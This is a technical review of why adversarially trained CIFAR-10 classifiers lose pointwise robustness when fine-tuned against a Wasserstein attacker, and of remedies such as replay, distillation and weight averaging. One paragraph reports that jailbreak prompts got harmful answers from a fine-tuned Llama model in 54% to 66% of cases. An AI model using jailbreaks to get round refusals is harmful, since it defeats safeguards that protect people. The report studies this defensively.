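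Wang and colleagues began pre-training at a learning rate of 0.2, so 0.1 is not extreme in itself. They also used momentum, which makes the steps effectively larger by carrying part of each update into the next. They then lowered the rate gradually towards zero, which lets the weights settle. Suddenly returning to 0.1 may have been too large a change for the settled weights. The Zhang network, which came from a run stopped soon after its first rate cut, gained 0.5 to 1.5 points at the same setting.

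#### Feature distortion

Training can also damage good features by changing only some of them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and a pre-trained feature already computes this sum. A new final layer multiplies the feature by a weight v, which starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in every training example.

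- If only v can change, it rises to 1 and the network is right everywhere.
- If the feature can change too, its coefficient on x₁ grows along with v. With very small steps, training stops at v ≈ 0.79 and a coefficient of about 1.27, because their product is 1.

In the second case, the correct coefficient on x₂ is still 1, but the network now computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, so its x₂ term is 21% too low. It still fits the training data perfectly because no training example involved x₂.

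Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all layers along with a new final layer, averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data. Training only the final layer averaged 83% and 66%. They proposed training the final layer first and then the whole network, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by ten points on shifted data and changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

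This problem doesn't arise in its original form in either of Bai and colleagues' procedures. Last-layer fine-tuning freezes the features, and whole-network fine-tuning keeps the trained final layer and adds only a little noise to it, which is close to the remedy. Kumar and colleagues also measured accuracy on unfamiliar images rather than resistance to attacks.

Their results suggest why the better procedure differed between networks. They found that last-layer fine-tuning has the advantage when the pre-trained features are very good, and that whole-network fine-tuning can do better when the features are weaker. The three networks with extra data lost less pointwise accuracy with last-layer fine-tuning at 0.1 than with whole-network fine-tuning at 0.01. The Zhang network, the least robust of the five, did far better with whole-network fine-tuning.

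#### Averaged weights

Many robust networks use weight averaging. During training, the developer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.995, the copy is roughly an average of the model's weights over the last 200 training steps, and the developer releases that copy. Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy without extra data and 0.73 points with it.

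The Gowal and Wang networks use averaged weights. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) followed Wang and colleagues' training configuration and changed only the loss, so its network almost certainly uses them too. The Zhang network probably doesn't, because it dates from 2019 and Gowal and colleagues wrote a year later that nobody had explored weight averaging in adversarial training. It is unclear whether the Chen and Lee network uses averaged weights.

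Bai and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't include weight averaging, so fine-tuning the whole network probably replaced averaged weights with ordinary ones in all three networks that lost robustness. Based on Gowal and colleagues' figure, this would lower robustness by about 0.7 points, or a quarter of the Gowal network's loss. The effect might be larger, since *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that averaging helps most when there is little robust overfitting. But in Gowal and colleagues' own experiments, averaging helped less when they used extra data.

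Bai and colleagues omitted several simple checks. They could have measured each network just after adding the noise, before any training, and averaged the weights during fine-tuning. It would also have been useful to compare resetting the last layer with continuing to train the old one.

### More robustness to lose

If a network is already more robust than training on 50,000 photographs alone can make it, any further training on only those photographs may reduce its robustness. The best RobustBench entry that uses no extra images, real or generated, has an AutoAttack accuracy of 58.09%. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% by pasting parts of training photographs into one another. The networks from Zhang and from Chen and Lee started below this level, and the other three started above it.

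The first two networks gained and the other three lost, as we would expect if fine-tuning pulls every network towards roughly 58% to 60%. The Wang network seems to have moved most of the way. After whole-network fine-tuning at 0.01, its clean accuracy was 84.45%, almost the same as the 84.55% that Wang and colleagues got with the same architecture and no generated images. Its pointwise accuracy had moved about two thirds of the way to that network's, though the two figures come from slightly different versions of PGD.

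The starting level doesn't predict the size of the loss very well. The Cui and Wang networks began within half a point of each other, with the same architecture and the same number of generated images, yet one lost 4.3 points and the other 10.2. It's unclear whether the length of pre-training explains the difference. Bai and colleagues list 200 epochs for the Cui network and 2,400 for the Wang network, but Cui and colleagues say they strictly followed Wang and colleagues' configuration, which would make the training lengths equal and leave the loss function as the main difference.

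A pull towards 58% also does not explain why the Cui and Wang networks collapsed at the higher learning rate, or why the Zhang network lost robustness in last-layer fine-tuning even though it started below 58%.

A high starting point and the loss of extra data predict nearly the same results for these five networks, because the extra data helped produce the high starting points. The predictions would differ for an early checkpoint from Wang and colleagues' training, when the network had seen generated images but was still only about 50% robust. If only the starting level matters, fine-tuning on photographs should improve this checkpoint as it improved the Zhang network. If removing the generated images is itself harmful, the checkpoint should gain less or even lose robustness. A network that passed 60% without any extra images would also separate the two explanations. Even if the starting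 level proved to be what matters, it would only identify which networks have robustness to lose, not explain how they lose it.

### Which explanations fit best

For whole-network fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the most convincing explanation is that the networks no longer train on the extra generated images. This fits the direction of change in all five networks, and the Wang network ended up with the clean accuracy of a network that had never seen generated images. The main alternative explanation is the training recipe shared by the three networks that lost robustness, especially their averaged weights. The new attack loss could plausibly account for another point or two. At a learning rate of 0.1, damage from the updates must be a large part of the explanation, because the Cui and Wang networks finished far below the level that training on the original photographs alone can reach.

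Last-layer fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because the Zhang network was pre-trained without extra images and still lost about as much robustness as the others, or more. The most likely cause is resetting the final layer and relearning it from 40,000 photographs, perhaps together with the W2 objective, which Bai and colleagues used in every run.

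## Do other fine-tuning experiments show the same loss, and what reduced it?

In other fine-tuning experiments, robust networks have lost between a few points of robustness and all of it. The loss depends largely on whether the images, the attack, or the use of adversarial training changes between pre-training and fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues changed both the images and the attack, and no other published experiment seems to have done this with networks trained on generated images. Studies that changed fewer things help to separate the possible causes, and some also tested remedies.

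### New images, same kind of attack

Adversarial training on one set of photographs can make a network more robust on another. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fine-tuned all the layers adversarially for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

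| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 45.8% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training, then last-layer fine-tuning | 46.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial pre-training, then whole-network fine-tuning | 57.4% | 33.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain depended little on ImageNet classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. In a test with smaller networks, removing 153 such classes from pre-training lowered robust accuracy by only 1.04 points.

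This result doesn't contradict the losses that Bai and colleagues found, because the two studies used different baselines. Bai and colleagues compared the same network before and after fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't do this, because their pre-trained network sorted pictures into ImageNet's classes and had no CIFAR-10 accuracy to measure. They compared the fine-tuned network with one trained only on CIFAR-10 instead. By that standard, the networks of Bai and colleagues also did well. After losing 1.43 points at its best setting, the Wang network scored 69.19% under twenty-step PGD, 12 points above the original TRADES network.

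The baseline in the table was also weak. It classified every attacked training image correctly but fewer than half of the attacked test images, a clear sign of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% without any pre-training, just by stopping training earlier. The two experiments differ in their details, but much of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 may have come from avoiding overfitting.

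#### Holding on to what pre-training taught

A robust start matters more when the new dataset is small. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, took a network that another team had trained adversarially on full-size ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. They fine-tuned it adversarially for 60 epochs at 8/255 on each of five datasets. On three of these, they also tried other starting points and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD:

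| Starting weights | Caltech-256 (objects) | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.78% | 3.73% | 3.59% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 39.86% | 19.68% | 13.32% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 48.37% | 26.60% | 19.80% |

The bird dataset has only about 30 training pictures per species, so a network can't learn much from it alone. On this dataset, the benefits of large-scale robust pre-training clearly lasted through long fine-tuning.

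The result on CIFAR-10 was less encouraging. The fine-tuned network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.46%, below the 53.08% of the TRADES network, which was trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The architectures differ, but robust pre-training on ImageNet evidently doesn't improve robustness as much as a million extra images of CIFAR-10's own classes.

Liu and colleagues then tried two common ways of retaining more from pre-training. One penalizes the network when its internal features on an attacked image move away from those of the original network. The other, known as replay, mixes selected ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data and gives them a separate final layer. On CIFAR-10, neither method improved clean or robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the constraints may have been strong enough to interfere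 with learning the new task.

Their own method, TWINS, retains much less. It uses the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both normally computed from the current batch during training. TWINS sends half of each batch through the network in this way and the other half through a copy that uses the means and standard deviations from pre-training. The two copies share all their other weights, and only the first is used after training.

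On CIFAR-10, TWINS raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.46% to 49.81% and clean accuracy from 89.77% to 91.24%. It also reduced robust overfitting, with accuracy under PGD falling by 0.83 points between the best epoch and the last, compared with 2.43 points for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pre-training statistics with means of zero and standard deviations of one, clean and robust accuracy both dropped, so the statistics themselves are useful.

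The improvement is small compared with the effect of other settings. Changing only the weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, moved the result of ordinary fine-tuning between 44.67% and 48.46%. On Caltech-256 and the bird dataset, TWINS slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. TWINS could also be applied to the networks that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned, since WideResNets also have batch normalisation. The stored statistics in those networks come from batches that included the extra images, so TWINS would preserve a little information about those images.

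#### A penalty for leaving the original model

CLIP is a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, which lets it sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned it adversarially on one dataset, TinyImageNet, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two penalties to the usual loss on attacked images:

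$$L(f_\theta(x'),y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_0(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here f₀ is the original CLIP, x is a clean image, x′ is its attacked version, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The α term keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original CLIP. The β term, which resembles the penalty in TRADES, keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images close to each other. The budget in the table is only 1/255.

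| Model | Clean, 16-dataset average | PGD, 16-dataset average | AutoAttack, 16-dataset average | PGD, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% | 0.39% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% | 19.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% | 14.84% |

Adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points. The penalties recovered most of that loss and raised average robust accuracy by about five points. The α term, which links the model to the original, accounts for only a small part of the robustness gain. Adding it alone raised average robust accuracy from 26.96% to 28.44%, and adding the β term as well brought it to 32.04% in that series of runs.

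The last column matters most for the CIFAR-10 case, because Bai and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their networks on the same kind of pictures. On TinyImageNet, the penalties lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps more of its general ability but learns less from the new data. CLIP had almost no robustness on TinyImageNet to begin with, so staying close to it limited how robust the fine-tuned model could become. Staying close to a network that is already robust on CIFAR-10 should reduce robust accuracy much less.

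The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied it to internal features instead of outputs, average robust accuracy fell to 22.90% or 24.53%, depending on how they measured distance. Both figures are lower than with no penalties at all. Liu and colleagues' feature penalty also failed, so two quite different experiments suggest penalizing differences in outputs rather than in features.

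The CLIP results also show that a weak attack can get the direction of a small change wrong. Measured with PGD on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 42.18% to 40.82% after adversarial fine-tuning, a loss about as large as the Wang network's in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. Measured with the stronger AutoAttack, it rose from 8.98% to 9.96%. PGD overestimates robustness far more for CLIP than for adversarially trained networks, so the same reversal is much less likely for the Wang network.

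Later work has tended to start from models with little robustness to lose. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) varies the attack strength during fine-tuning. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) freezes the pre-trained model, trains a component that processes each image before the model receives it, and then trains a new last layer. Neither design can show how to preserve robustness a network already has. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes preserving robustness through fine-tuning as an open challenge.

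### New attack, same images

Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness when the images stay the same. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a developer learns of new attacks one at a time and updates the network for each. The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

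In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained a network for 100 epochs against l2 attacks, which limit the sum of the squared pixel changes. They then fine-tuned it for ten epochs against StAdv, an attack that bends the picture slightly by moving its pixels, then for another ten against l∞ attacks at 8/255. Each round used only the newest attack. They repeated the sequence with a penalty on changes in the network's outputs.

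| Latest training attack | Penalty | l2 accuracy | StAdv accuracy | l∞ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | no | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% |
| StAdv | no | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% |
| l∞ | no | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% |
| l2 | yes | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% |
| StAdv | yes | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% |
| l∞ | yes | 69.15% | 47.33% | 42.08% |

Without the penalty, ten epochs of training against StAdv lowered l2 accuracy by 24 points. The next ten, against l∞ attacks, restored all of it but lowered StAdv accuracy by 43 points. The loss therefore depends heavily on how similar the attacks are. Both l2 and l∞ attacks alter pixel values, so training against one also helps against the other, whereas StAdv moves pixels.

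The pointwise and W2 attackers in the experiment by Bai and colleagues differ only in how they divide the budget among images, so changing the attack should reduce pointwise accuracy only slightly on its own. The Zhang network and the Chen and Lee network fit this expectation, since both gained pointwise accuracy when Bai and colleagues fine-tuned all the networks' layers.

#### A bound on the gap between attacks

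The penalty comes from a bound on how differently a network can perform under two attacks. Write h(x) for the network's raw outputs on image x. Suppose the loss ℓ changes by at most M₁ when the outputs move by a distance of 1. If one attack turns x into x₁ and another turns it into x₂, the difference between the two losses is at most M₁ times the distance from h(x₁) to h(x₂). Going from h(x₁) to h(x₂) by way of h(x) can't be shorter than going directly, so

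$$\ell(h(x_1),y)-\ell(h(x_2),y)\le M_1\big(\|h(x_1)-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x_2)-h(x)\|_2\big)$$

Dai and colleagues average this over n images and replace each distance with the largest one that the attack can cause. Write R₁(x) and R₂(x) for these largest distances on image x. If L₁ and L₂ are the expected losses under the two attacks, and L₁ is the larger, then with high probability

$$L_1-L_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(R_1(x_i)+R_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

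The term D accounts for the error from using only a sample of images. With 10,000 images and a loss between 0 and 1, D is about 0.014 at 95% confidence.

If neither attack can change the outputs much, the two losses must be close. Dai and colleagues' penalty, adversarial l2 regularisation, therefore measures the largest output change that the current attack can cause and adds the average to the loss. It resembles the second term of TRADES but uses Euclidean distance instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

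The bound alone doesn't make a network robust. A network that gives the same outputs for every picture has no gap between attacks but is useless, so training still needs the ordinary loss. The bound also applies to losses, not accuracy, and the theorems of Le and colleagues show that the two can disagree. While the network trains only on StAdv, the penalty limits only the changes that StAdv can cause and doesn't directly limit the term for l2 attacks.

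With the penalty, l2 accuracy fell by 7.62 points in the StAdv round instead of 24.25, and the network also ended up more robust to StAdv. Part of the benefit came from the first stage of training. The network trained with the penalty already had 48.23% accuracy against StAdv before training on that attack, so it had much less to learn. To isolate the effect during fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues took ImageNette networks trained without the penalty and added it only for fine-tuning, for 144 pairs of old and new attacks. Accuracy against the worse of the two attacks on each image generally improved, by as much as 8.66 points. A version of the penalty that needs less computation, with random noise in place of an attack, often lowered this accuracy.

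Bai and colleagues' loss already contains a similar penalty, inherited from TRADES, but the altered images come from the W2 attack, which may move images on which the loss rises gently by much less than 8/255. Dai and colleagues' results suggest also penalising output changes under the pointwise attack during fine-tuning. Another option is to keep training on the old attack. When Dai and colleagues did this without the penalty in the StAdv round, l2 accuracy was 57% to 58% instead of 45.45%.

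The experiments do not settle whether it is better to fine-tune or to train from scratch with all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with the penalty gave a higher average accuracy across the four attacks tested, but training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

### No more adversarial training

The largest losses occur when developers switch from adversarial to ordinary training for fine-tuning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pre-trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels. The networks learned by solving puzzles, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the same pictures with labels, either freezing the pre-trained layers or letting every layer change. Their results cover three kinds of puzzle.

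| Layers trained in fine-tuning | Kind of fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layers only | ordinary | 79–87% | 3–18% |
| New layers only | adversarial | 73–82% | 33–45% |
| All | ordinary | 93–95% | 0% |
| All | adversarial | 85–86% | 50–51% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers removed all the robustness, while freezing the pre-trained layers preserved a little. Adversarial fine-tuning mattered far more than adversarial pre-training. Networks with ordinary pre-training also reached 50% to 51% after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 47.22% for adversarial training from scratch.

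Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of pre-training data, which came from Tiny Images. Raising it from 30,000 pictures to 150,000 increased robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning of all layers from 49.64% to 50.61%. Rebuffi and colleagues gained 8.6 points by keeping 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images in the batches throughout training. Their set was larger and had labels, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that extra pictures help most while the network is still training on them. This fits the idea that the networks of Bai and colleagues lost robustness because fine-tuning no longer included their extra pictures.

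#### Attacks and natural changes

Ordinary fine-tuning affects robustness to attacks differently from robustness to natural changes in the images. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to fine-tune 231 models from an image model that had no adversarial training. They tested the models with attacks of size 1/255 repeatedly during fine-tuning, as often as every 50 updates at the start.

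Robust accuracy rose at first because the new parts of the model started from random weights and had to learn the task. It then fell while clean accuracy kept improving. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after roughly 400 updates and ended near 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily alter. A model can gain its last few points of clean accuracy by relying on such features.

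Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuning method clearly affected the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They compared methods by measuring the area under the curve of the best combinations each one reached. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.21 for BitFit, which changes only the constants added inside each layer, 0.11 for training all the weights, and 0.06 for training only the last layer. On harder datasets, methods that adjust the middle of the network tended to do better.

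To test robustness to natural changes, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs or sketches. Accuracy rose, levelled off, and then declined slightly at the end. Peak accuracy on the unfamiliar styles ranged from about 61% when only the last layer was trained to about 73% when all the weights were. A developer who checked only natural changes could therefore miss a large loss of adversarial robustness.

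Synthetic pre-training has also done reasonably well on natural changes. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) compared models pre-trained on 1.2 million pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion with models pre-trained on similar numbers of real photographs. After fine-tuning, those pre-trained on synthetic pictures were slightly less robust to natural changes. This is weak evidence about robustness to attacks, because the two kinds of robustness behaved so differently in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

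Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model on answers written by people or by language models. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 47.2% of harmful requests after training on human answers, but to 2% to 4% after training on synthetic ones. With jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals, the rate was higher after training on synthetic answers (59% to 66%) than on human ones (54.5%). This is only a loose parallel, because the synthetic data was in the fine-tuning set, not the pre-training set, and refusing a harmful request is a very different task from recognising a slightly altered picture.

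### Which remedies suit the CIFAR-10 networks?

Four remedies could be added to Bai and colleagues' procedure without retraining from scratch. Only one of them, the choice of settings, has any direct evidence from fine-tuning networks trained on generated images.

#### Keep the generated images in the batches

If the networks lost robustness because fine-tuning left out the generated images, the obvious remedy is to include them. At the 0.3 ratio of original images that worked well in pre-training, a batch of 512 would contain about 154 original images and 358 generated ones. Fine-tuning would take no longer for the same number of updates.

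Replay has worked poorly in other experiments. It didn't help Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a similar result for natural changes in pictures. When an ImageNet network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%, or to 63% if ImageNet pictures stayed in the training data. But replay didn't preserve any more of the network's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on changed pictures exceeds what its accuracy on familiar ones would predict.

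Those experiments replayed pictures from a different task with different classes. Generated CIFAR-10 pictures have the same ten labels as the photographs, so replaying them adds examples of the same task rather than a competing one. Training from scratch on such mixtures works very well, which makes replaying generated pictures the most promising of the four remedies. It should help most when the whole network is fine-tuned, where missing images best explain the losses. Nobody seems to have tested it in short fine-tuning runs against a W2 attacker.

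#### Distil from the starting network

Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Here, the developer would keep a frozen copy of the starting network and penalise the fine-tuned network when its outputs differ from the copy's, as PMG-AFT does with CLIP. This is easier for CIFAR-10 than for most fine-tuning tasks because the classes stay the same, so the two networks' outputs match one to one.

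It would make more sense to apply the penalty to clean images and pointwise attacks, and leave the W2 attacks to the main loss. The starting network is worth imitating on images changed by up to 8/255, since it still classifies about two thirds of attacked test images correctly. A W2 attacker may change some images much more, to where the starting network is often wrong, and imitating it there would teach the new network the same mistakes. The CLIP experiments support comparing outputs but provide no evidence about networks trained on generated images.

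#### Average the old and new weights

A developer can also mix the two networks after fine-tuning. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against l∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for ten epochs against another kind of attack. They then combined the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_w = w\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

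Moving w from 1 to 0 gradually traded one kind of robustness for the other. With w = 0.9, mixing in weights fine-tuned against l2 attacks made the network more robust to l∞ attacks than the original. The mixtures need no further training, so a developer can test many values of w and choose the preferred balance.

Mixing works because both networks start from the same weights and stay fairly close to them. It might fail for the Cui and Wang networks after whole-network fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1, which damaged them badly. After last-layer fine-tuning, both networks compute the same features, so averaging their last layers gives exactly the average of their raw outputs, even though the new layer started from random weights.

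Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from random weights and don't mention using generated images. They also didn't test a W2 attacker. Mixing worked well for l2 and l∞ attacks, so there is reason to expect it to work for two attackers that differ only in how they spread their budget. It would be the easiest remedy to try on networks that are already fine-tuned.

#### Limit the pointwise loss when choosing a network

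Bai and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest W2 accuracy on validation images. They could instead have chosen the highest W2 accuracy among epochs that lost no more than, say, one point of pointwise accuracy. Such a limit might reduce the pointwise loss while keeping most of the W2 gain, since a gentler setting for the Cui network kept most of the gain with less than a third of the loss.

That comparison uses test results, which a developer shouldn't use to choose a network, and it covers different settings rather than different epochs of one run. Pointwise accuracy fell in all 24 runs with the Gowal, Cui and Wang networks, so a stricter limit that allowed no loss would have ruled out every epoch that Bai and colleagues chose in those runs, though other epochs may have done better. Each epoch had only about 80 updates, so measuring pointwise accuracy after every epoch would probably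 have caught an early peak like the one Li and colleagues saw.

Applying the limit requires suitable validation images. The starting networks had almost certainly trained on most of the photographs that Bai and colleagues set aside, so fine-tuning could appear to cause a large loss when the network only fit those photographs less closely than before. Newly generated images would avoid this problem, although they are only an approximate substitute for new photographs.

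## Would training from scratch with a combined objective avoid the loss?

Nobody appears to have trained a network from scratch with a combined objective to avoid the loss. Bai and colleagues proposed such an objective in 2025 and wrote that it "might be necessary" for networks pre-trained on huge datasets, but left it for future research because of the computation involved. Related experiments suggest that training from scratch would matter less than the generated images and pointwise penalty it would include, both of which a developer could also use in fine-tuning.

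The combined objective adds the pointwise penalty of TRADES to the W2 penalty that Bai and colleagues used in fine-tuning:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta A_2(\theta)+\gamma A_\infty(\theta),\qquad A_p(\theta)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_p(\delta)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big]$$

Π₂(δ) contains every way of moving the images within the W2 budget δ, and Π∞(δ) contains every way of moving them within the pointwise budget. The combined objective reduces to the fine-tuning loss when γ = 0 and to TRADES when β = 0.

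A network trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with. To find out whether it had lost pointwise robustness, a developer would have to compare it with a second network, trained on the same images with TRADES alone.

### Does the pointwise term add anything?

On paper, the pointwise term looks redundant. Every permitted pointwise attack is also a permitted W2 attack at the same budget, so A∞ can never exceed A₂, and

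$$\beta A_2\;\le\;\beta A_2+\gamma A_\infty\;\le\;(\beta+\gamma)A_2$$

If training could reduce the exact W2 penalty (A₂) to zero, the pointwise penalty (A∞) would be zero too, but no network gets close to zero on both the clean loss and the penalties. Slightly lowering a high A₂ doesn't force A∞ down, and A∞ can even rise as long as it stays below A₂.

Training with a combined objective could still reduce pointwise robustness, as the earlier example with four images shows. When the images lie at distances 2, 9, 9 and 9 from the boundary, the pointwise attacker causes errors on 25% of them and the W2 attacker on 100%. At distances 2, 7, 20 and 20, each attacker causes errors on 50%, counting whole images only. An objective based on W2 errors alone favours the second set of distances, although it doubles the pointwise errors. Adding the pointwise errors with equal weight doesn't change the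 choice, because the totals are 125 for the first set and 100 for the second. The objective favours the first set only if pointwise errors count more than twice as much as W2 errors. Whether a combined objective prevents the loss therefore depends on the weights the developer chooses.

The pointwise term would also make up for weaknesses in the W2 attack. An exact W2 attack would cover every pointwise attack, but W-PGD doesn't, because it may move gentle images by much less than the pointwise limit. The batch-by-batch version used in training is weaker still on some networks. Bai and colleagues found that it left the Zhang network with 63.99% accuracy, compared with 57.56% for the full W-PGD attack and 70.61% for a pointwise one. On the Cui network, the batch version and the full attack left almost the same accuracy, 76.57% and 76.54%. An attack can cause more errors overall than a pointwise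 attack and still fail on many images where the pointwise attack would succeed. Cross-entropy is also only a stand-in for accuracy, so a lower W2 penalty doesn't guarantee fewer errors under either kind of attack.

Those accuracies are far above the test results for the same networks, so Bai and colleagues probably measured them on training photographs. If so, the Cui and Wang networks already classified more than 90% of these photographs correctly under pointwise PGD before fine-tuning, compared with about 71% of the test photographs. A pointwise penalty on the training photographs would then have few errors to correct. It could keep the network from getting worse on those photographs, but it might do little for the test photographs, where the robustness was lost.

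### What would it cost?

Most of the computation goes into attacks and is measured here in passes, each of which runs a batch of 512 images forwards and backwards through the network. The W2 attack takes 20 passes. Before each update, Bai and colleagues also estimated Υ, the root-mean-square steepness of the whole dataset, from a random 4,000 of their 40,000 training photographs, or about eight more batches. The combined objective needs a second attack, which is also assumed to have 20 steps in the table.

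| Passes per update | Fine-tuning by Bai and colleagues | Combined objective, 4,000 images for Υ | Combined objective, 10% of 20 million images for Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 attack | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pointwise attack | – | 20 | 20 |
| Estimating Υ | 8 | 8 | 3,906 |
| Batch budget and weight update | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 52 | 3,950 |

A 10% sample of 20 million generated images contains 2 million, and estimating Υ would take 99% of the computation. Bai and colleagues recognised that this was infeasible and suggested subsampling.

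Subsampling should work well because the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If the squared steepness varies between images with a standard deviation three times its mean, a random sample of 4,000 gives Υ to within about 2.4%, whether the full set has 40,000 images or 20 million. The sample should contain original and generated images in the same proportions as the training batches. Bai and colleagues found that samples of 4,000 gave better estimates for the Cui and Wang networks than for the less robust ones. They also tried smoothing the estimate over successive updates, but the best run for every network used only the latest sample.

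Even with a fixed sample, training from scratch with the combined objective would take about 250 times as much computation as the fine-tuning runs. It needs 52 passes per batch, and the Wang network processed 120 million images in pre-training, counting repeats, compared with at most 800,000 in fine-tuning. Ordinary TRADES with a ten-step attack takes about 12 passes per batch, so the combined objective would also take more than four times as much computation as the original pre-training. Trying three values each for β and γ would require nine such runs.

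### Training against several attacks at once

The closest experiments trained networks to resist several kinds of pixel change at once, measured by the l1 and l2 distances as well as l∞. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. These studies report accuracy on the union of the attacks, which counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

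Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two objectives. For each image, MAX trains on whichever attack produces the highest loss, while AVG trains on all the attacks and averages their losses:

$$\text{MAX: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k\max_{r\in S_k}L(f(x+r),y)\Big]\qquad\text{AVG: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\max_{r\in S_k}L(f(x+r),y)\Big]$$

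S₁ to Sₙ are the sets of changes that the n attacks allow. The combined objective resembles AVG, since it is a weighted sum.

They also proved that some pairs of attacks conflict. In their model, each example has one strong feature that usually matches the label and d weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An l∞ attacker can reverse the correlation of every weak feature with tiny changes but can't flip the strong one, while an l1 attacker, whose total change is limited, can flip the strong feature but can't reverse all the weak ones. A classifier can therefore resist the l∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the l1 attacker by relying on the weak ones. At the attack strengths in the theorem, no classifier has an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

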